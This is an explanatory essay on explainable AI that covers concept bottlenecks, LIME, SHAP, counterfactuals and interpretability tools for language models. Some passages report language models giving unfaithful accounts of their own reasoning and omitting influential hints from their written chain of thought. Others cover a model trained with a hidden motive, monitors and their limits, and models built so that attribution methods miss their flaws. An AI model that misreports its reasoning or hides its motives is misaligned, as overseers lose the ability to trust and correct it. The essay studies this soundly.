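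Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argues in an essay that the field gave up on neurons too early. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative responses are counted separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and concedes that the figures depend on how strong a response must be to count and on what counts as one job.

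Even a correct label for a neuron only partly explains the network's answer, because a neuron can respond to handlebars without affecting that answer. Researchers have to switch the neuron off and see whether the answer changes.

### Building named concepts into the network

Labelling neurons after training relies on luck, because the network may have no neuron for the concept a user cares about. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, make sure that it does by splitting the prediction into two steps:

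c = g(x), then y = f(c)

The network g turns the raw input x into scores c for concepts that people have chosen and named. The function f then calculates the output y from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues built one such model to grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. Another model identified 200 bird species from 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

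Suppose the bank gives a network a year of the loan applicant's bank statements. The network scores "heavy debts" at 0.9 and "unsteady income" at 0.6, and the second step is a short formula:

log-odds of default = −3 + (heavy debts) + (unsteady income)

The total is −1.5, which again means an 18 per cent risk and a refusal. The loan officer notices that her income looks unsteady only because she changed jobs eight months ago. The officer sets the "unsteady income" score to zero, and the risk falls to 11 per cent, below the bank's limit. An ordinary network has no such score to correct. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on the knee X-rays, and correcting two concepts per image cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

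On the knee task, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as an ordinary network, but on the bird task the best of them had an error rate of about 20 per cent, against roughly 18 per cent for the ordinary network. Someone also has to label every concept in the training data. The officer can read only the second step, and still can't see why the network scored her income at 0.6.

Concept scores can also carry information that the concepts' names don't cover. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had a model tell odd digits from even ones using only its scores for two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five. Those scores should have been useless for pictures of other digits, yet the model did clearly better than chance, evidently by using small differences between the scores. At the bank,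 the score for "unsteady income" might rise slightly for people who live in a certain district, if that helped to predict default. The officer would then see a reasonable-looking criterion without knowing that the model was using the applicant's district.

Designers can round each score to yes or no, which removes most of the room for hidden information but often reduces accuracy somewhat. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) proposes giving the extra information a separate channel so that it no longer distorts the named concepts. Users still cannot read that channel, but they can see that it exists.

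### A second network that writes the reasons

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to explain its classifications in sentences. An image classifier first picks a bird's species. A second network receives the species and the image's features and writes, for example, that the bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye.

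Such a sentence can go wrong in two ways. "This bird is sitting on a branch" may be true of the picture but fits almost any species. A definition from a field guide fits the species but may mention a red eye that the photograph doesn't show. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, therefore combines two aims:

loss = relevance loss − λ × expected reward

The relevance loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the words that people used to describe the image. The reward is the probability that another classifier, given only the sentence, assigns to the right species. The number λ sets the balance between the loss and the reward.

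Neither aim concerns what made the image classifier choose the species. The second network could do very well by mentioning the red eye even if the classifier had relied on the water in the background. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this by calling their sentences justifications rather than introspective explanations of how a network reached its output. Miller similarly separates justification from explanation. DARPA cited their work in its call for proposals and also did not require the second network to identify the first one's features.

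In *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), Hendricks and colleagues reported that such systems may also mention features that are typical of a species but absent from the image. They added a step that checks each phrase against the image, which makes the sentences more accurate about the bird but no more faithful to how the classifier reached its decision.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

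A large language model needs no second network, because a user can ask it a question and then ask why it gave that answer. It produces the explanation the same way it produces the answer, one likely word after another. Nothing in this process ensures that the explanation describes the calculation behind the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a simple case. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer Anthropic, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. To trace the calculation, they built a more readable substitute for parts of the network and mapped which of its features affected which others. They tested such maps by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as expected.

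The trace showed two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, something like "about 36 plus about 60 is about 92". The other used only the last digits to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This is a correct way to add, and a user would have no reason to doubt the explanation, but the trace showed that the model had used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately, because getting sums right improved its predictions. They report that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only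 about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use it to produce the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often such reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

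Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity was not the cause. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set.

Later studies were more encouraging about difficult problems. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, used hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, and found that the reasoning nearly always showed the hint's influence. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that longer written reasoning generally made it easier to detect what a model was doing. Written reasoning therefore seems most informative when the model could not have reached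 the answer without it.

Newer models meet that condition less often. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The loan applicant's case probably doesn't meet the condition either, because a strong model can judge a covering letter without writing out any steps, and the reasoning it prints may have had little to do with the verdict.

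### Turning internal activity into text

If people could read a model's internal activity, they could learn what its written reasoning leaves out. *LatentQA* describes a language model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce. Training examples are hard to find because researchers seldom know what a given list encodes.

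Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without such examples. They use two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and has to work out the original numbers, producing an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average squared distance between them:

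loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

A text therefore scores well if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect reconstruction.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discouraged this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalising drift during the main training. The texts helped trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. They suggested that the model had classed the writer as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that combined English translations of prompts with untranslated foreign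 replies.

They also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the output. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text for the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The change worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is evidence that the text partly described a real plan for the rhyme.

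The texts also contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes one text that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to an input that did not contain it. Anyone can catch such a mistake by checking the input, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The company also tested the tool on a model trained to have a hidden motive. Automated investigators identified the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool and less than 3 per cent without it.

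A text that correctly describes an activation may not explain the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts can reveal traits a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. If the bank used a language model to read covering letters, an auditor might discover that the model had inferred the applicant's gender. The auditor would need a further test, like the one with the rhyme, to find out whether this affected the result of the application.

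In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a language model to write example texts that strongly activate a chosen pattern in another model. The examples did so for 89 per cent of the sparse-autoencoder features held out of training. Anyone with access to the other model can check the examples by running them through it, but the reader still has to work out what they have in common.

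*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, including ones that never appear in its output. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) made this technique more reliable by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work, and towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was going better. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.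 Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

### Language models designed to be readable

A few groups try to build readable language models from the start, which is closer to DARPA's proposal to change how networks learn. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), trained small models in which almost all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The researchers could then follow the full calculation behind simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark in a line of code. They found it hard to keep models this readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

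The start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, in February 2026. It extends the concept bottleneck to text by passing the model's internal activity through a layer of concepts before generating the next word. It is much larger than Gao and colleagues' models but still small compared with the leading language models. It may also have the problem of hidden information, since a concept's score may carry information that its name doesn't describe.

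### What users gain and what they have to trust

The main argument for deep explanation is that it lets people keep using the strongest models, including for tasks such as reading X-rays, where short rules can't replace them. Access to a model's internals can also reveal things that don't show in its outputs. In the addition example, the answer was right and the explanation was sensible, so only someone who looked inside the model could have discovered the mismatch.

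A fluent explanation may be convincing without being faithful. Hendricks's bird sentences and Claude's account of its addition both read well, but a user can't check either. Defenders of these explanations can reply that researchers can check them, and discovered these problems by doing so. They can add that imperfect explanations are still useful, because a developer who monitors thousands of cases can learn a lot from reasoning that mentions a decisive hint only some of the time.

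The second reply works much better for the developer than for the applicant. She has one decision to understand, and if the explanation leaves out the decisive factor in her case, its success in other cases does not help her. (Whether a model's explanations at least help people to predict it is a separate question, which needs experiments.)

Critics also object that many of these tools were made for specialists. Anthropic itself says that sparse autoencoders and similar tools produce complex results that trained researchers must interpret. Its newer tool writes plain prose, but readers still need the skill to recognize which kinds of statement tend to be invented. The tool also takes a lot of computation, since it generates hundreds of tokens, or pieces of words, for every activation it reads.

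Users could arguably benefit indirectly, as patients benefit from laboratory tests they cannot read. But the loan applicant would then be relying on an auditor's word, whereas DARPA wanted the person who relies on a system to understand it. Concept bottlenecks help her more directly, provided that a few named concepts are enough for the task and the designer has limited the hidden information in their scores.

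All of these methods require training the network or looking inside it, except asking a language model for its reasons. A bank that rents a model over the internet can usually do neither, so it has only the model's inputs and outputs to work with.

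## Model induction: a simple account inferred from a black box

A bank that can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can still alter one fact in an application, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. In model induction, researchers do this systematically. They vary the inputs, record the outputs, and then fit or search for a simple account that a person can read. David Gunning, the manager of DARPA's programme, concedes in *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, that the result may not be the exact algorithm inside the black box.

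### LIME: a simple model near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that describes how a model's output changes close to one particular input, rather than describing the whole model. Even a complex model can behave simply within such a small region, much as a winding road looks almost straight over its next ten metres.

Suppose the bank rents a language model that scores covering letters from 0 to 1 for "stable circumstances". The loan applicant's letter scores 0.4. LIME explains this score in four steps.

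1. **Perturb.** Make several thousand copies of the letter, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. **Query.** Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. **Weight.** Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original letter.
4. **Fit.** Pick a few words and give each a number, so that a starting value plus the numbers for the words still present comes as close as possible to the model's scores.

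The result might be 0.5, plus 0.2 for "promoted", minus 0.3 for "temporary". The loan officer can see that "temporary" lowered the score most, and that the letter would have scored about 0.7 without it.

Formally, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black box, x is the original letter, z is an altered copy and z′ is the list of words that remain in it. L is the total squared gap between the two models' answers. The weight for closeness, πₓ(z), is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is a width that the researcher chooses. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02. Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the version for text, it rules out any explanation with more than a set number of words.

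LIME explains a text model's output in words, even though the model may represent words as long lists of numbers. For photographs, it divides the picture into patches and greys some of them out. Relying on words and patches limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no selection of patches will reveal the reason.

In one example, a classifier sorted internet discussion posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94 per cent accuracy on posts held out of training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were atheist. Accuracy was still high on the test posts because they had the same kind of headers. On web pages about religion, the classifier was right only 57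 per cent of the time.

Their best-known demonstration used a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations for the same ten pictures.

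| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since a highlighted patch of snow is hard to miss. But 12 students had already suspected the snow, and the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. LIME's designers had also planted the flaw, which was of a kind that patches of an image can show, and the students had been trained to look for such flaws. The AFCEA article appears to describe the same case, but presents it as a surprise that researchers came across, which makes it sound like better evidence than it is.

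### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's numbers depend on settings that researchers choose largely by judgment, such as the width σ. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) started instead from properties that a feature attribution should have, and identified Shapley values as the method that satisfies them. Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players. In Lundberg and Lee's version, called SHAP, the players are the input features and the winnings are the difference between the output being explained and the average output.

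Suppose another lender's model uses only income and debt to output a probability of approval. The average output across all applicants is 0.60. For the loan applicant, the expected output is 0.50 if we know only her income, 0.40 if we know only her debt, and 0.20 if we know both. Each fact's share of the drop from 0.60 to 0.20 depends on which one we learn first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders.

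| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 to 0.50: −0.10 | 0.50 to 0.20: −0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.40 to 0.20: −0.20 | 0.60 to 0.40: −0.20 |
| **Average** | **−0.15** | **−0.25** |

The two averages add up to −0.40, exactly the fall to be explained. For any number of features M, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

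The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the fraction is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The average output plus the contributions must equal the model's output. A missing feature must contribute zero. And if the model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before, whichever other features are present, its contribution must not fall. Exact calculation becomes impractical as features are added, because 30 features already have more than a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee also prove that LIME's fitting step yields Shapley values if it uses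 a particular weighting formula, which allows a good estimate from far fewer queries.

They also tested whether the results match how people share out credit. In one story, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly and earned $5 together, because their profit depended on the best score. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and nothing. The 52 people who read this story, and 30 who read another about symptoms of illness, gave answers much closer to SHAP's than to those of rival methods. This supports SHAP as a fair way to divide credit, which is different from telling someone what to do. The expected output for someone with the applicant's income and unknown debts is 0.50, which is 0.30 higher than hers, but she might read −0.25 as meaning that ordinary debts would raise her output by 0.25.

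### Copying the whole model

An imitation model covers all of the black box's predictions instead of just one. Researchers run the black box on many inputs and train a simpler model to give the same answers. The simpler model is often a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction.

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described an influential version called TREPAN twenty years before LIME. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data further down the branches. If only nine patients in the records are over 60 with normal blood pressure, it has to choose the next question using only those nine. TREPAN can generate more patients who fit the description and use the neural network to label them. It considers at least 1,000 real or generated cases before choosing each question, and it first extends the tree where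 that could most reduce disagreement with the network. Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 questions, though one question could combine several conditions, such as "are at least two of these three things true?"

They measured accuracy against the true answers and fidelity against the network's answers.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Ordinary tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's agreement with network |
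|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees that copied a network predicted better than the trees that learned directly from the data. A black box can therefore be a useful step towards a readable model that replaces it. The trees are less reliable as explanations of the network, since the tree and the network disagreed on one case in seven in the promoter task. Later methods improved agreement only modestly in some tests. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports an agreement score (F1) of 0.842 on a small prostate cancer dataset, compared with 0.820 for a standard tree-learning method.

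A team at Texas A&M University in DARPA's programme used imitation, which it called "mimic learning". *XFake* (Yang, Pentyala and colleagues, 2019) applied it to political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. A neural network learned to separate true claims from false ones using facts such as the speaker and the context, and 80 decision trees then learned to copy its scores. Users could open each tree and follow the path a claim took through it. Few people would follow 80 paths, so in practice they would probably rely on a chart of how much each fact mattered. This part of the system was right 67.1 per cent of the time on claims divided about evenly between true and false. Yang and colleagues don't say how often the trees agreed with the network. They report that explanations helped 147 online participants to predict the system's behaviour but also slowed them down, and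 they give no figures for either effect.

### The smallest change that reverses the result

The refused applicant may not care how the model works in general. A counterfactual explanation tells her what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person refused a loan with an income of £30,000 who would have received it with £45,000. They propose searching for an altered input x′ that minimises

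λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the gap between the model's output and y′, the output the person wants. The second is the distance between the altered input and the real one. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′, so it finds a small change to the input that achieves this.

Comparing the sizes of changes requires a common scale for dollars, years and percentages. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies from person to person, then add up the results. This tends to produce changes to only one or two inputs, which are easier to understand. Under the bank's original formula, the applicant could have got the loan by cutting her debt payments by about 6 percentage points or by earning about $11,700 more. If debt payments typically vary by 10 points and incomes by $15,000, these changes have distances of 0.6 and 0.8,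 so the search selects the cut in debt payments. If incomes typically vary by $25,000, the raise has a distance of 0.5, so the search selects the raise instead, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

A poor distance scale can also produce counterfactuals with impossible values. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam and race, then searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. One student with a grade average of 3.7 would have needed −1.6. Rescaling the distances changed this to a sensible 3.5. The search had also given students fractional values for race. When the researchers allowed only the two recorded values, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white, which is good evidence that the network used race. But a counterfactual that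 leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it gives only one of the changes that would have worked.

Counterfactual explanations fit only loosely under model induction. They come from experiments with inputs and outputs, but nobody infers a simpler model from the results. Wachter and colleagues place their proposal outside the earlier classifications. Their search also uses the model's gradients, which outsiders usually cannot see, though a slower search can use outputs alone. The main difference for users is that a counterfactual need not be approximate. Anyone who can run the model can enter the altered application and check whether the answer changes.

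A counterfactual is therefore a true statement about the model, but not necessarily good advice. It holds everything else constant, while a person who changes careers to earn more may also change other facts that affect the decision. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time the applicant reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could promise to honour a counterfactual if the applicant meets its terms within a set period.

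### What access from outside makes possible

Model induction methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a bank can apply LIME to a random forest this year and a neural network next year, and compare the explanations. These methods also leave the black box unchanged, so the bank doesn't lose accuracy, as it might by switching to a points card.

Model induction doesn't need access to a model's internals, but it does need to query the model many times. In one of their timings, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of an input to explain a single prediction. This took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, but explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. A bank can pay for thousands of queries, while the applicant normally gets one answer, so she depends on the bank or an outside auditor to run the experiment and report it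 honestly.

Model induction doesn't change the model, so its faults remain. A doctor can correct the pneumonia model's predictions by redrawing its asthma curve, but a loan officer who crosses out "temporary" in LIME's explanation doesn't change the language model. Somebody would have to retrain or replace it.

### How the experiment shapes the explanation

The bank's points card shows how much a local explanation depends on the range of inputs sampled. The card adds a point if debt payments take 35 per cent of income or more, and the applicant's take 40 per cent. If LIME samples only values between 37 and 43 per cent, the output never changes and debt gets a weight of zero. If it samples values from 20 to 60 per cent, the explanation shows that debt raises the risk. Both explanations are correct over their own ranges, but the first would leave the applicant thinking that her debts didn't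 matter.

On a curve that rises and falls, even the direction of a fitted line can depend on the range it covers. Wachter and colleagues fitted straight lines to the same point on such a curve, and some sloped up while others sloped down. Someone who wanted a score of −10 and trusted the line for the narrowest range would have aimed for an input of −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. LIME also picks its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

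Correlated features cause a deeper problem, which also affects SHAP. Suppose a lender's model uses income and ignores time in the job, but the two always rise and fall together in its records. The average output is 0.60, and for people with the applicant's income it is 0.40. Since everyone with her income has also been in their job for the same time, knowing only her time in the job gives 0.40 too. The feature added first therefore gets the whole fall of 0.20 and the second gets nothing, so each contributes −0.10 when averaged over the two orders. SHAP thus attributes half the fall to a feature the model never used, and the applicant might stay in a job she dislikes as a result.

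Lundberg and Lee's definition has this result because it measures what knowing each fact reveals about the output. Their practical shortcut is to treat the features as independent and fill in the unknown ones from other people's records. Time in the job then correctly gets zero, but the calculation now includes people who don't exist, such as someone with a senior manager's income in the first week of a first job. The black box learned nothing about such people, so its outputs for them may be erratic. Neither version is simply a mistake, since the definition describes what the facts reveal about the output and the shortcut describes how the model reacts to combinations it may never receive. A user who sees only a bar chart cannot tell which version produced it.

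Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same output, and a theorem limits what SHAP and similar attribution methods can reveal about a model's behaviour. A developer can even build a model whose flaws these methods miss, so a reassuring explanation is weak evidence when it comes from someone with a reason to hide those flaws.

### Can an approximation explain?

Rudin objects that an explanation which matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. This objection applies most directly to imitation models. The heart disease tree disagreed with its network about 6 patients in 100. If those disagreements matter, a doctor cannot rely on the tree to explain the network; otherwise, the hospital could use the tree and drop the network. Someone who can run both will notice when they disagree, but it is harder to notice when they agree for different reasons.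 For example, an imitation of COMPAS that uses race might match COMPAS's predictions even if COMPAS does not use race. Rudin would therefore call these accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. She also warns that anyone looking for faults now has two models to check.

Her argument is weaker against accounts that are not meant to be complete. The statement "With debt payments of 34 per cent you would have got the loan" can be exactly true even though it describes only part of the model's behaviour and could not replace the model.

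Some philosophers go further and defend accounts that are partly false. Physicists learn a lot from idealised models that ignore air resistance, and *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* argues that LIME works in much the same way. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise points out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, though she separates useful idealisations from deceptive explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies to Rudin and adds the condition that people must stay aware of where the explanation departs from the model.

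That condition is reasonable, but ordinary users can seldom meet it. A physicist knows that air resistance matters for a feather, but the applicant has no idea whether LIME's straight line suits her case. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of how well the simple model fits the altered copies. This would help her notice a poor fit, but she still couldn't tell whether LIME had split the weight between two correlated facts.

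*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that these methods can give people some grasp of how a model's inputs and outputs are connected, but cannot explain why the model produces the outputs it does. For some purposes the weaker kind of understanding is enough. A developer who sees snow highlighted in a picture of a husky needs only a clue, because the developer can then test the classifier on huskies with and without snow. The applicant cannot run such a test, so an approximate list of weights is a poor basis for deciding which debt to pay off. A counterfactual that the bank has checked against the model and is willing to honour would serve her better.

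## Proofs and automated tests of explanations

Researchers can learn a lot about an explanation without asking anyone to read it. They can prove what a given kind of explanation can and cannot reveal, or run a program that compares an explanation with the model's behaviour. Most of this work is about faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches the model, because that doesn't depend on the reader.

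### What a feature attribution can hide

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete, meaning that their numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. Both are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with these properties can fail to answer some of the questions people most want to ask.

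Suppose three lenders each have a model whose only input is the share of income an applicant spends on debt. Applicants are split equally among five debt levels, and the table gives each model's probability of approval at each level.

| Debt payments | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **40% (the loan applicant)** | **0.40** | **0.40** | **0.40** |
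| 50% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The applicant's output is 0.10 below average in all three models. Since debt is the only input, every complete method must attribute −0.10 to it in each model. But if she cut her debt payments to 30 per cent, her chance of approval would rise to 0.70 under model A, stay the same under model B and fall to 0.20 under model C. She cannot learn from the attribution which of these would happen. A neural network trained on odd data could learn something like model C, even though it would be an absurd lending policy.

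Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such models always exist under two fairly mild conditions. Pick any behaviour near the applicant's own figures and any attribution, and some model has both, because its outputs for distant cases can make up the difference. Now imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the input increases. The theorem states that

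(chance of recognising a rising model) + (chance of recognising a falling model) ≤ 1

where each chance is for the least favourable model of that type. Tossing a coin scores exactly 1.

One condition is that the baseline includes cases outside the range the user is asking about, though a single training example is enough. The other is that the family of models is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but the bank's original formula does not. In that formula, the applicant's debts contributed +0.6 because they were 15 points above the typical borrower's, and dividing 0.6 by 15 gives the true weight of 0.04.

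A worst case proves little about ordinary cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and used attributions to predict the effect of changing one input by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was hard because it treated each pixel as a separate input.

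People use SHAP to make forecasts, although it was designed only to divide credit among a model's inputs. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's overall result.

The theorem does not apply to gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes, or to direct queries to the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to find out whether small changes to ten inputs affect an output. This would detect over 90 per cent of real effects with no false alarms, provided that the output never changes too abruptly. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but checking a single counterfactual takes only one query.

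*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable, and formalises the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. If income and time in the job nearly always rise together, a bank's model could switch from relying on one to relying on the other when it is retrained, without any change in accuracy, and a faithful ranking would have to switch too.

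### What readers have to bring themselves

A loan officer wants to know when the model is wrong. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from knowing what the model will decide and from knowing the right answer, in this case who will repay. They argue that an explanation computed from the model alone can help the officer predict the model's decisions, but can't help with the other two unless the officer already knows something about the task.

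An explanation can help a person predict a model's hidden decision, even if the person has no relevant knowledge. Once the decision is visible, the explanation can add no information about whether it is correct, because it comes from the same model. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of characters with sport, but not whether the link is right, so it can do no better than accept every decision.

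People can do better than the alien because they have intuitions about the task. A judge who sees that a prediction of reoffending relied on race, or treated more education as a danger sign, has grounds to doubt it. The doctors who distrusted the asthma rule used this kind of knowledge. Intuitions can also mislead by making a valid pattern look like a mistake. In one dataset of real and fake hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake. The fakes were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city rather than a particular street.

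The proof assumes that the model's output already makes the best use of everything the model contains. If a network's internal activity contained signs of an error that its output did not reflect, an explanation could reveal them. Chen and colleagues also suggest adding information from outside the model, such as how often the model is right when "Chicago" is an important word. Their result concerns what a perfectly rational reader could learn, so it sets an upper limit that real readers may not reach.

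### Deleting features and planting answers

If an explanation correctly identifies the features that mattered, removing them should change the output. A deletion test removes features from most to least important and records the model's score after each step. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "wolf" because of the snow. One heat map ranks the snow first, and the score falls to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as the program greys out three patches. Another ranks the ears and muzzle above the snow, and the score goes to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.2 for the first map and 0.6 for the second, and lower is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also describes an insertion test, which starts from a blurred image and restores the most important parts first, so the score should rise quickly.

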